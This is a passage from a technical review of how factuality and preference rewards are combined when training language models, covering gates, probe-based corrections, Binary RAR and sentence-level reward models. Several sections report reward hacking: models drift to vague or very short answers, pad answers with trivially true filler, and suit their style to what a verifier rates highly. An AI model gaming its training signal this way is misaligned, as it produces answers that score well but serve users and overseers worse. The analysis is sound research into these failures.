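$$Pq-\mathbb{E}[Pq]=q\,(P-\mu_P)+\mu_P\,(q-\mu_q)-\mathrm{Cov}(P,q)$$

The first term shows that a difference in precision changes the product in proportion to q. A product therefore rewards accuracy more in answers that are already good than in poor ones.

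This is encouraging for factuality, but the chat experiments used a very mild factor. With α at 0.00133, an answer of average length keeps 99.87% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 99.73%. By contrast, multiplying by precision removes 10% of the reward for one error in ten claims. Token counts are also exact, whereas fact-checkers often reject true claims. A comparison of five rewards on the same models gives more direct support for softer rules in factuality training, since the softer merges kept more coverage.

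The way Li, Lou and colleagues chose α may carry over more easily. Early in training, they measured how often a top-scoring answer of average length would still earn at least the group's average reward. They chose the largest α for which this happened at least 99.9% of the time. A developer could choose the power of P with a similar test, checking that well-liked answers with typical precision do not get below-average rewards.

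### Rewarding corrections one claim at a time

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) avoids scoring whole answers. The team, at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, trained Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. The model's answers to their prompts contained about 65 checkable items on average, 15 of them unsupported, so a hard gate on whole answers would have blocked almost all of them.

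Their system uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. One probe finds the checkable items in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false. When the estimate reaches 0.7, Gemma gets a separate prompt about that item. It can maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it writes a short passage to go with its choice. In the Curie biography, a retraction would withdraw the year 1905, and a correction would replace it with 1903.

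The reward for that passage is a product:

$$R=\text{legibility}\times\text{substantiveness}\times\text{probe score}$$

Two further probes supply the last factor, one for corrections and one for retractions. Prasad and colleagues trained them to predict how Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, would grade the passage. The probes predict only whether a passage resolves the error, so the original Gemma separately checks whether it is readable and specific. Because the scores are multiplied, a passage that fails either check gets no reward from its probe score. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 with probes, compared with an estimated $344,000 with Gemini.

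Since Gemma's verdicts are yes or no, this product works as a series of gates. A passage gets −0.2 if it is illegible or badly formatted, and 0 if it is vague, mentions the checking set-up, or does something other than the intended action. The rest receive their probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

A cap then favours specific corrections. A correction that fails a stricter test of specificity can earn at most 0.65, and a retraction's score is multiplied by 0.65, which limits it to about 0.62. Gemma therefore earns more by attempting a specific correction when the probe would put its chance of success above 0.62, and by retracting otherwise. Without such a limit, retracting would be the easy way to earn reward, since before training Gemini accepted 69% of Gemma's retractions but only 15% of its corrections.

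Prasad and colleagues added a penalty on retractions that rises whenever they make up more than 40% of the total, much like the Lagrange multipliers that Moskovitz and colleagues used. Gemma still took time to balance retractions with fixes. After 60 training steps, it properly retracted half of the false claims that the probes detected and fixed under 3%. After 360 steps, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%.

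The gates never reward the model for maintaining a claim, even when the claim is true and the alarm was false. As a side effect, Gemma went from keeping its claim in roughly 38% of false alarms before training to almost never keeping it afterwards. There is about one false alarm per answer, so the trained model retracts or "corrects" roughly one true item in each answer.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, meaning unsupported items per answer. It describes the whole system, including the probes that run while the model writes. Items that the model fixes or properly retracts count as removed, and true items that it spoils count as new errors. The reduction has three parts:

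| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions inserted into the answer make the text that follows more accurate | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged errors, minus the new errors they cause | 13 |

The 58% reduction also includes the effect of best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged item, the model writes 32 passages, a majority vote picks the action, and the system keeps the passage with the highest probe score. This sampling adds little, since the counts that Prasad and colleagues publish imply a reduction of about 57% with a single passage. The monitoring matters much more, since the untrained Gemma achieves a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and insertions. So more than half of the 58% reduction does not depend on reinforcement learning.

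When used without the probes, the trained model makes 10% fewer unsupported claims than the original and seems just as helpful. Its answers contain as many checkable items as before, and Gemini preferred them to the original model's in 50.9% of about 1,000 pairs. That test did not cover answers with inserted corrections, which are interrupted by remarks such as "actually, let me check that". About 3% of those answers became incoherent. In one, Gemma retracted its claim to know of a court case it was explaining, then kept alternating between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it. The effect of the full 58% reduction on helpfulness is therefore unknown. Prasad and colleagues also did not compare their product with a weighted sum.

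### A penalty that grows with task success

With a factual gate, an answer's quality counts only if the answer is accurate. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reverses this order for a medical model with 235 billion parameters, penalizing errors only once an answer is otherwise good.

The task score, $R_{\text{task}}$, comes from a checklist for each question. A language model decides whether the answer meets each item, and the weighted result runs from 0 to 1. A separate claim checker searches medical sources for evidence. The team started with a weighted sum that included a fixed penalty on the hallucination rate, here the share of claims the checker could not confirm. They say a model can exploit this sum by diluting its errors with true statements of little value, or by avoiding errors through shorter, more cautious answers.

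Against dilution, they group claims that mean the same thing, keep one from each group, and weight it by saliency. The penalty is the weighted share of errors:

$$H=\frac{\sum_k w_k e_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the checker refuted claim k or could not settle it, and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_k$ is the highest embedding similarity between the claim and any sentence in the answer. The weights are meant to penalize errors in central statements more than errors in passing remarks.

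Grouping stops a model from repeating the same true claim in different words, but the weights are less effective against filler claims because they compare each claim with the answer's own sentences, not with the question. If an answer has ten claims, each with a weight of 0.9, and one is wrong, H is 0.10. Adding ten true side remarks with weights of 0.5 lowers H to 0.064. If each remark has a short sentence to itself, its weight may well be 0.9 too, which would lower H to 0.05, the same as without weights.

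Against excessive caution, the team made the penalty conditional on the task score:

$$R=R_{\text{task}}-\lambda H,\qquad \lambda=\sigma\!\left(10\cdot\frac{R_{\text{task}}-0.85}{0.2}\right)$$

The logistic function σ raises the penalty along an S-shaped curve, from almost zero at a task score of 0.75 to almost full strength at 0.95. The team chose these thresholds after looking at the distribution of task scores. This design is meant to let the model learn to reason about medicine before errors reduce its reward. The table shows the rewards for answers with a weighted error share of 5% or 20%.

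| Task score | Penalty weight λ | Reward, H = 0.05 | Reward, H = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.825 | 0.750 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.900 | 0.751 |

In the last column, an answer with a task score of 0.80 earns more than one with 0.95. This happens because the penalty grows so quickly with task score in the middle of the range that a better answer can earn a lower total. Near a task score of 0.85, this occurs once H exceeds 8%. A model that makes many errors could then raise its reward by leaving out something useful. The formula also barely penalizes errors in poor answers. At a task score of 0.70, even an answer with no confirmed claims would lose less than 0.001.

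These problems may have been uncommon, because error rates were low. In an ablation, Dou and colleagues trained the same intermediate model three ways. When they rewarded only the task score, the model reached about 0.68 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, but its hallucination rate rose to 8%. A fixed penalty reduced hallucinations but badly lowered the HealthBench score. The new rule cut the hallucination rate to about 3.5% and kept the HealthBench score at about 0.665. These results are good evidence against the fixed penalty they tested, but the new rule changed the weighting and the gate together, so the ablation does not show which one helped.

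The results for the finished model are similar. Compared with a version trained without the factual reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the HealthBench score dropped from 66.2 to 65.1. Losing about one point to roughly halve the errors looks worthwhile for medical advice. The team measured the errors with a more careful version of the checker used in training, so part of the gain could reflect that checker's biases.

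Baichuan-M3 also multiplies rewards when training on simulated consultations. The reward for each turn is the reward for the whole consultation multiplied by a factor. This factor is about 0.1 for a serious fault such as repetition and about 0.9 for a slight one such as stiff phrasing. If a turn has several faults, only the lowest factor applies. When the team instead penalized the whole conversation for repetition, the model repeated itself less, but its questions no longer followed logically from one another. Penalizing only the turn at fault reduced repetition while keeping the sequence of questions logical.

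### Fixed penalties for any error

A penalty that looks strict can still be one term in an ordinary sum. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to search for related work and write peer reviews of scientific papers. If a review cites even one paper that the model did not retrieve, the whole review receives −1. Su and colleagues call this zero tolerance and argue that one invented reference ruins a review's credibility.

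But the −1 penalty for invented references is added to rewards for format, tool use, consistent citations and similarity to a human review. The similarity reward alone ranges from −2 to 2, and an improvement of about half a standard deviation from the average adds a full point. A review with an invented reference can therefore outscore one with no invented references. The penalty is also the same for one invented reference as for five.

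Training still worked well, raising the average score on this term from −0.82 to 0.86. If clean reviews earn +1, as the positive average suggests, about 93% of the trained model's reviews were clean, compared with 9% before. Similarity to human reviews also improved. Checking a citation against a search log is much easier than checking a medical claim, and the model can always avoid the penalty by citing only what it has found. The check does not test whether a cited paper supports the review's point, and it treats a real paper recalled from memory as invented.

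### Gates written into a judge's instructions

A developer can also leave the reward formula unchanged and instruct the judge to put accuracy first, using clarity and completeness only to choose between equally accurate answers. The judge then combines these criteria itself, and its verdict is the only reward.

Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much such instructions can matter in *Beyond Rubrics*. A language model drafts several sets of instructions from 100 examples in each domain, and the method keeps the set that helps the judge most on those examples. The instructions give a procedure for comparing answers and can specify when factuality takes priority over following the user's instructions. On the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, they raised the judging accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 69.1% to 84.4% and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 52.2% to 64.3%. When DeepSeek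 wrote a new list of criteria for each question, accuracy was lower than with no guidance, at 65.0% for DeepSeek and 50.5% for Qwen.

However, the priorities did not transfer well. For Qwen3-8B, the instructions developed for factuality made it 7.7% less accurate, in relative terms, at recognizing answers that stay on topic, while those developed for staying on topic made it 21.3% less accurate on factuality. A judge that puts accuracy first may therefore become worse at assessing the qualities that the preference reward is supposed to cover.

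Written gates also give developers less control than a formula does, because developers don't set how large a gain in clarity makes up for an error. Yue and colleagues had their judges choose among answers, whereas many GRPO set-ups require a separate score for each answer. They have not yet used the instructions in reinforcement learning, where a model could learn to exploit whatever the judge overlooks.

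## Rewarding only error-free answers and leaving quality to the starting model

Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR), from the October 2025 paper *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, has no preference term. An answer earns 1 if a verifier finds nothing in it that contradicts a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The method relies on the KL penalty to protect relevance, completeness and clarity. The penalty keeps the model close to Qwen3, whose developers had already trained it to write the kind of answers people prefer.

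The team took training prompts that involve checkable facts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, it saved up to ten web pages in advance. During training, the model writes eight answers per prompt. For each answer, a search picks eight passages from the saved pages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside them. Qwen3-32B is instructed not to count omissions, or statements the passages don't mention, as errors.

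This test is more lenient than VeriScore, which counts every unconfirmed claim against the answer. Some leniency is necessary because, before training, the biographies Qwen3-8B wrote for one evaluation contained 30.0 claims on average, of which only 8.8 were correct. If a single unconfirmed claim failed an answer, almost none would pass and GRPO would have little to reinforce. The drawback is that the test doesn't penalize invented details that are too obscure for the passages to cover.

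### What the KL penalty preserves

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximize

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

Adding a multiplier c for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+c=0$$

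and therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a binary reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every error-free answer and 1 for every other answer. Error-free answers all gain the same factor, so if the starting model was three times as likely to write one of them as another, the trained model is too.

Suppose the starting model writes biographies of Marie Curie, and the only mistake it ever makes is the year of her physics prize, which was 1903. It gives 1905 in 60% of the biographies, 1903 in 30%, and no year in 10%. Once training has removed the wrong answers, 75% of the biographies give the right year and 25% give none. The reward is 1 in both cases, so the three-to-one ratio comes entirely from the starting model. If the starting model never gives 1903, the trained model can only leave the year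 out.

The same arithmetic explains how a model can learn when to decline a question. On short factual questions, Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same full reward as a correct answer. If the starting model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 9% of the time, and with "I don't know" 1% of the time, removing the wrong answers would leave it answering correctly almost 99% of the time. On a harder question, with 1% correct answers, 95% wrong ones and 4% "I don't know", it would decline 80% of the time. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test about well-known and obscure subjects, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%.

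The formula also shows how strong the penalty would have to be to matter at the optimum. If the starting model's answers are error-free with probability a, then the optimal model's are error-free with probability

$$\mu=\frac{a\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-a+a\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

Dymetman (2026) calculates in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a target of 90% requires β = 0.23 if a is 10%, and β = 0.45 if a is 50%. The Binary RAR team tested values such as 0.001 and 0.003. At 0.003, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is roughly 10 to the power of 145, so the optimal model would make practically no errors that the verifier can detect. The optimum at 0.001 would be practically the same. In the experiments, though, the two values led to very different models, so the formula describes an optimum that training did not reach.

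One reason could be that GRPO does not optimize exactly this goal. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that GRPO's penalty behaves differently from the KL term above. When training settles, GRPO has multiplied each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with the answer's expected advantage, rather than by $e^{r/\beta}$. But all error-free answers to a prompt have the same reward, so they have the same expected advantage and the same factor. The ratios between their probabilities should therefore stay the same, at least in this analysis, which ignores GRPO's limit on the size of each update.

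A more serious difficulty is that a real model may be unable to drop its errors without changing anything else. Dymetman illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols, where a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. Each choice depends only on the previous symbol, so the model cannot use the first symbol when it picks the last. As β falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the probability of its most likely sequence, the same symbol three times, rises from 37% to 97%. The ideal model would give about half of its probability to six valid sequences that the toy model by then almost never produces. Even a toy model that could represent the ideal collapsed when β was low, because the reward pushed it so hard early in training. A language model writing long answers can most easily avoid errors by writing shorter ones.

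### Why longer answers fail more often

Binary RAR, like the hard gate, is harder to satisfy with a longer answer. The table assumes that each claim has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, and that the model writes eight answers per prompt.

| Claims per answer | Chance that an answer is error-free | Groups of eight with no passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 35% | 3% |
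| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 96% |

Groups with no passing answer give GRPO no signal. With 20 claims per answer, about one in eight answers passes on average. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, it has an advantage of +2.65 and the others each have −0.38, so training pushes the model strongly towards similar answers. If the group contains answers of different lengths, the passing answer is probably one of the shorter ones, since an answer with 10 claims is about eight times as likely to pass as one with 30.

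The ideal optimum also favours short answers. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write an answer with 5, 20 or 50 claims. Among its error-free answers, 82% have five claims and under 1% have fifty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* says that the method preserves the distribution of error-free answers. This is true of the optimum, but the average length in this example still falls from 25 claims to about 8.

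In practice some claims are much safer than others, which helps the method. Removing a claim with a 50% chance of being right doubles the answer's chance of passing, while removing one with a 99% chance raises it by only 1%. The reward therefore gives the model the most incentive to drop the claims it is least sure of, and a moderate KL penalty may be enough to stop it from dropping the safe ones.

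The signal also weakens as the model improves. If 90% of answers pass, all eight pass in 43% of groups, and those groups give no signal either. More detailed scores produce fewer ties but don't prevent them. In *ConRub-Med* (2026), which scores medical answers against a checklist, the share of groups with identical scores rose from 2.80% in the first pass through the data to 7.73% in the third, mostly because every answer in the group got full marks. A common response is dynamic sampling, which filters out prompts whose answers all pass or all fail, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). With Binary RAR this would save computation, but many of the discarded prompts would be those that call for the longest answers.

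### Results on Qwen3

The team compared Binary RAR with fine-tuning, DPO and two other rewards. Their hallucination rate is the average share of unsupported claims on two tests, a biography-writing test and WildHallucinations, which covers real people, places and other subjects, many of them rare. AlpacaEval gives a length-corrected win rate for answers to general instructions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

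| Training | Hallucination rate, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, Qwen3-4B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.9% | 54.7% | 66.2% | 41.7% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with high VeriScores | 60.9% | 55.7% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0% | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, judge's score | 65.4% | 55.0% | 68.1% | 42.3% |
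| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2% | 46.9% | 38.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 53.9% | 37.7% | 43.0% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, Binary RAR and the continuous claim score reduced hallucinations by similar amounts. Nearly all of the gap was in biographies, where the hallucination rate was 45.8% with Binary RAR and 51.7% with the continuous score; on WildHallucinations the rates were 29.2% and 29.5%. The two methods differed more on AlpacaEval, where the score barely changed with Binary RAR but fell by 12.5 points with the continuous score. On the smaller model, Binary RAR had a clearer advantage in factuality and a smaller one on AlpacaEval.

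The biographies suggest that the model learned to be selective. After training with Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B wrote 13.6 claims per biography instead of 30.0, but the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Cutting claims at random would have left about 4.0 correct ones. Claims that were wrong or that the checker could not confirm fell from 21.2 to 5.0. This drop also suggests that the model did not resort to inventing unverifiable claims, which the training reward would have allowed but this test would have counted as errors. Five wrong or unconfirmed claims per biography is still a lot for a method that rewards only answers without contradictions.

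Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the win rate without length correction barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Binary RAR slightly raised the average across ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding, from 61.6 to 62.2, whereas the continuous score lowered it to 59.6. However, binary RAR lost two points on IFEval, which tests instructions such as a required format or length, while the continuous score gained 1.5.

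Some details of the comparison favoured the continuous score. The VeriScore reward and the final factuality test used the same instructions for extracting and verifying claims, so the VeriScore baseline was trained on something very close to the test. The team also stopped VeriScore training after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, to limit the damage to other abilities. Longer training might have reduced hallucinations further but would probably have lowered AlpacaEval even more.

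The judge's score did not track accuracy well. In one published example, correcting a factual error in an answer raised the score by only 0.1. Training on the judge's score alone made hallucinations more common and raised the larger model's AlpacaEval score by just 0.3 points. That small gain suggests Qwen3 had little left to learn from this judge, which may be why omitting a preference term did so little harm. The approach would work less well from a model without Qwen3's earlier training, which is why Li and colleagues added a preference reward when they started from a base model.

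The experiments do not compare Binary RAR with a weighted sum of factuality and preference rewards. The continuous baseline rewards supported claims, and the appendix describes how it extracts and verifies them but mentions no judge term. The results therefore show that Binary RAR protects quality better than a claim score alone, but not that it does better than a claim score combined with a preference reward, such as the judge term that protected the win rate in Chen and colleagues' weighted sum. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, later compared Binary RAR with a sum that included such a term, and the two finished within 0.7 points of each other on average F1 for each of four models.

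### How hard the reward is to game

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* states in its plain-language summary that models "can't cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers", but the team's ablation contradicts this. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The reward gives full marks to a biography consisting only of "Marie Curie was a physicist", or to one that places her prize vaguely "in the early 1900s". Training discourages such answers because the starting model rarely writes them.

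A made-up example shows how a small change in β could have such a large effect. Suppose training can reach two models. One writes answers of the usual length, passes 90% of the time and has a KL distance of 5 from the starting model. The other writes only brief answers, passes 97% of the time and has a distance of 40. Each model's score is its pass rate minus β times its distance. With β at 0.001 the scores are 0.895 and 0.930, so training favors the brief model. With β at 0.003 they are 0.885 and 0.850, so it favors the fuller one. The right value depends on how much accuracy the model can gain by being brief, so a β that works for one model and set of prompts may fail for another.

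Rewarding factuality alone has caused the same problem in other work. In early runs for *From Refuse to Richness*, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the team added a minimum-length check. A developer who drops the KL penalty has to reward the qualities it helped preserve, as *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* does by combining a binary factuality score with other scores.

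Binary RAR prevents a model from making up for errors by adding true statements, because any detected error loses the reward. Each extra statement also adds a risk of error. The team found that its VeriScore-trained model had drifted towards irrelevant facts and trivially true general remarks, whereas the Binary RAR model gave more specific guidance in the team's published example.

To find out which part of the design mattered, the team tried three variations:

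- The first gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore exceeded 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The reward remained sensitive to an answer's style, and the answers became less useful.
- The second rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, so that claims without relevant evidence no longer counted against the answer. The model responded with statements that were correct but less relevant, and AlpacaEval fell.
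- The third kept the verifier that reads the whole answer but asked it for a rating from 0 to 10. The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly.

The team concludes that the reward works because it combines a check of the whole answer with a pass-or-fail score. The first variation shows that a pass-or-fail score isn't enough by itself, but its threshold was very loose. An answer with eleven supported claims and ten unsupported ones would pass, and a model could still reach the threshold by adding filler claims. A fairer test would check claims one at a time and fail the answer if the evidence contradicted any of them. Without that test, it is unclear whether checking the whole answer at once adds anything beyond failing answers for a single error.

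The β ablation has a similar gap, since the team reports it only for Binary RAR. A stronger KL penalty might also have protected the model trained on the continuous score, but it would not have scaled the probability of every error-free answer by the same factor. Under a continuous score, two error-free answers can earn different rewards if the checker fails to confirm a true but obscure claim in one of them. Training then favours the answer with the more familiar facts.

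Long training runs create a further risk for any method that relies on the starting model for answer quality. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes ProRL, which periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training because the accumulated KL penalty otherwise stalls progress. Binary RAR relies only on the reference model to keep answers full and relevant. If answers have become shorter before a reset, the penalty will from then on keep the model close to those shorter answers.

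## Scoring each sentence separately with fine-grained reward models

Under Binary RAR, a biography with one wrong date gets no reward, and training then makes its true sentences less likely along with the false one. Most long answers contain both true and false sentences. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer financial questions from supplied documents. On average, 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were wrong, but nearly 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one answer with an error.

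In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained separate reward models for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and attached each reward to the stretch of text the model scored.

### Marking errors instead of ranking answers

The experiment used ambiguous questions from ASQA. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-large, a small model by today's standards, on 1,000 human-written answers and had it answer the remaining questions using Wikipedia passages. Fifteen screened workers then marked the errors in about 3,350 of its answers. They highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and facts that the passages contradicted or did not confirm. They also marked passage sentences containing information missing from the answer. This took about six minutes per question, no longer than comparing four answers.

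Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But they agreed on whether a sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant in 83% of cases, and on whether a sentence contained a factual error in 92%. Wu and colleagues chose their scoring units accordingly:

| Reward model | Unit | Score | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Sub-sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.3 | 69.6% |
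| Factuality | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 0.5 | 77.8% |
| Completeness | Whole answer | Any number | 0.3 | 70.9% of pairs |

The same workers also ranked whole answers, and a preference model trained on their rankings predicted the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. Judgments about which answer is better seem to have been harder to learn from than judgments about whether a sentence is true.

### Where each reward lands

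The reward for the token at position t is

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[\,t=T_j^k\,]\;w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model k's score for segment j, $w_k$ is that model's weight, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the segment's last token. The final term is the KL penalty, applied to each token.

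A four-sentence biography of Marie Curie with the wrong prize date would earn these rewards, leaving out the KL penalty:

| Sentence | Relevance | Factuality | Reward at its last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| With her husband Pierre she discovered polonium and radium. | +1 | +1 | 0.8 |
| In 1905 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. | +1 | −1 | −0.2 |
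| She died in France in 1934. | +1 | +1 | 0.8, plus 0.3 × completeness |

Correcting the date would raise the total by 1.0, while deleting the sentence would raise it by only 0.2 and might lower the completeness score. A reward based on precision barely distinguishes the two edits because it only measures the share of errors. Here, each true, relevant sentence adds to the total, so the model is also rewarded for adding more of them.

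Wu and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that uses a second network, the value model V, to predict the reward still to come. Each token's advantage depends on how far later rewards differ from those predictions:

$$A_t=\sum_{t'\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\delta_{t'},\qquad \delta_{t'}=r_{t'}+\gamma V(s_{t'+1})-V(s_{t'})$$

The surprise δ at one token also changes the advantages of the tokens before it, by an amount that shrinks with distance. Wu and colleagues used λ = 0.99 for the single preference score and λ = 0.95 for the fine-grained rewards. To see the effect, let each Curie sentence have ten tokens, set γ to 1, and assume that the value model expected no error and was right about everything else. The wrong date then produces one surprise of −1, at the end of the answer with a single score and at the end of the third sentence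 with sentence scores. The advantages at the last token of each sentence are:

| Sentence | One score for the answer | Sentence-level scores |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace (true) | −0.74 | −0.36 |
| Discoveries (true) | −0.82 | −0.60 |
| Prize (false) | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Death (true) | −1.00 | 0 |

With a single score, the true sentence about Curie's death is penalized more than the false one. Sentence-level scores remove the penalty from the text after the error, but not from the text before it. A well-trained value model would make the penalties in both columns more precise, since its prediction would drop as soon as "1905" appeared. With a single score, the value model has to learn which words cause low scores using only the total for each answer.

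### Results against a single score

A side experiment gives the cleanest evidence that it matters where the reward is placed. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. One version scored the whole text at the end, while the other gave each sentence the change in score it caused. These changes add up to the final score minus a constant, so both versions rewarded the same thing. The toxicity of the worst of four samples averaged 0.130 with the single score and 0.081 with sentence scores, which also produced more fluent text. However, the two runs used different KL penalties, each chosen to reach a similar level of fluency.

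In the question-answering experiment, the reward models themselves supplied the automatic scores on 948 test questions:

| Training | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| PPO with one preference score | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| PPO with three fine-grained rewards | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

The human evaluation is stronger evidence, because the last model was trained on these same scores. Workers who marked errors in answers to 200 questions found fewer factual errors with the fine-grained rewards than with the preference score. They judged the fine-grained model's answers more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. But on overall quality, the fine-grained model won 61 comparisons (30.5%) and lost 49 (24.5%), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The fine-grained reward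 models also had different training data and made better predictions than the preference model, so the results are better evidence for the whole method than for sentence-level placement of the rewards.

### What the weights changed

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight and left the other two alone:

| Relevance weight | Average length | Relevant sub-sentences | Factual sentences | Completeness score |
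|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 74.9 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 98.7 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 109.6 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Factuality rose by ten points although its weight never changed. When the penalty for irrelevance was smaller, the model took more material from the passages, and that material was nearly always accurate. A smaller penalty also raises the reward for a true but irrelevant sentence. Without commas, such a sentence earns 0.5 minus the relevance weight, which is positive in all three settings. If a comma divides it into two irrelevant parts, its total reward is −0.3 at the highest weight, −0.1 at the middle one and 0.1 at the lowest.

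Removing the relevance reward produced answers with an average length of 179, full of copied and repeated passages. Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly, ignored the passages and hallucinated often. The factuality weight is therefore not the only reward weight that affects factuality.

### Sentence labels without reinforcement learning

Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, carried sentence-level feedback over to a simpler kind of training. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) resembles DPO but needs only a good or bad label for each answer, not a pair. That makes it easy to apply to sentences, which rarely come in matched pairs. FactAlign adds two losses:

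$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}+2\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fKTO}}$$

The first loss applies to whole answers. An answer to a factual question counts as good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75. This loss also uses general preference data, which provides the training signal for helpfulness. The second loss applies to single sentences, given the text before them, and a sentence counts as good only if a checker supports every claim in it. After each round of training, the model writes new answers for the next round.

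Three rounds of training raised the F1@100 of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 61.7 to 86.5. Most of the gain came from making more claims. Claims per answer doubled from 67 to 135, while precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%, so unsupported claims per answer rose from about 15 to about 28. The sentence-level loss still seems to have improved precision, which in single-round runs was 78.4% with it and 73.3% without it. Helpfulness on MT-Bench, a chat test graded from 1 to 10, rose from 4.41 to 5.70 for Gemma but only from 7.38 to 7.44 for Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Amatya and colleagues later confirmed a gain for the released model but could not reproduce one by retraining.

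DPO's loss for an answer is a sum over its sentences, so it raises the probability of false sentences in the chosen answer and lowers that of true ones in the rejected answer. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, delete both from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in }y_c}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i)}-\beta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in }y_r}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j)}\right)$$

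Each sentence's probability still depends on the question and the sentences before it. If the Curie biography were the chosen answer, training would raise the probability of its three true sentences and leave out the one about the prize. If it were the rejected answer, training would lower the probability of only the sentence about the prize.

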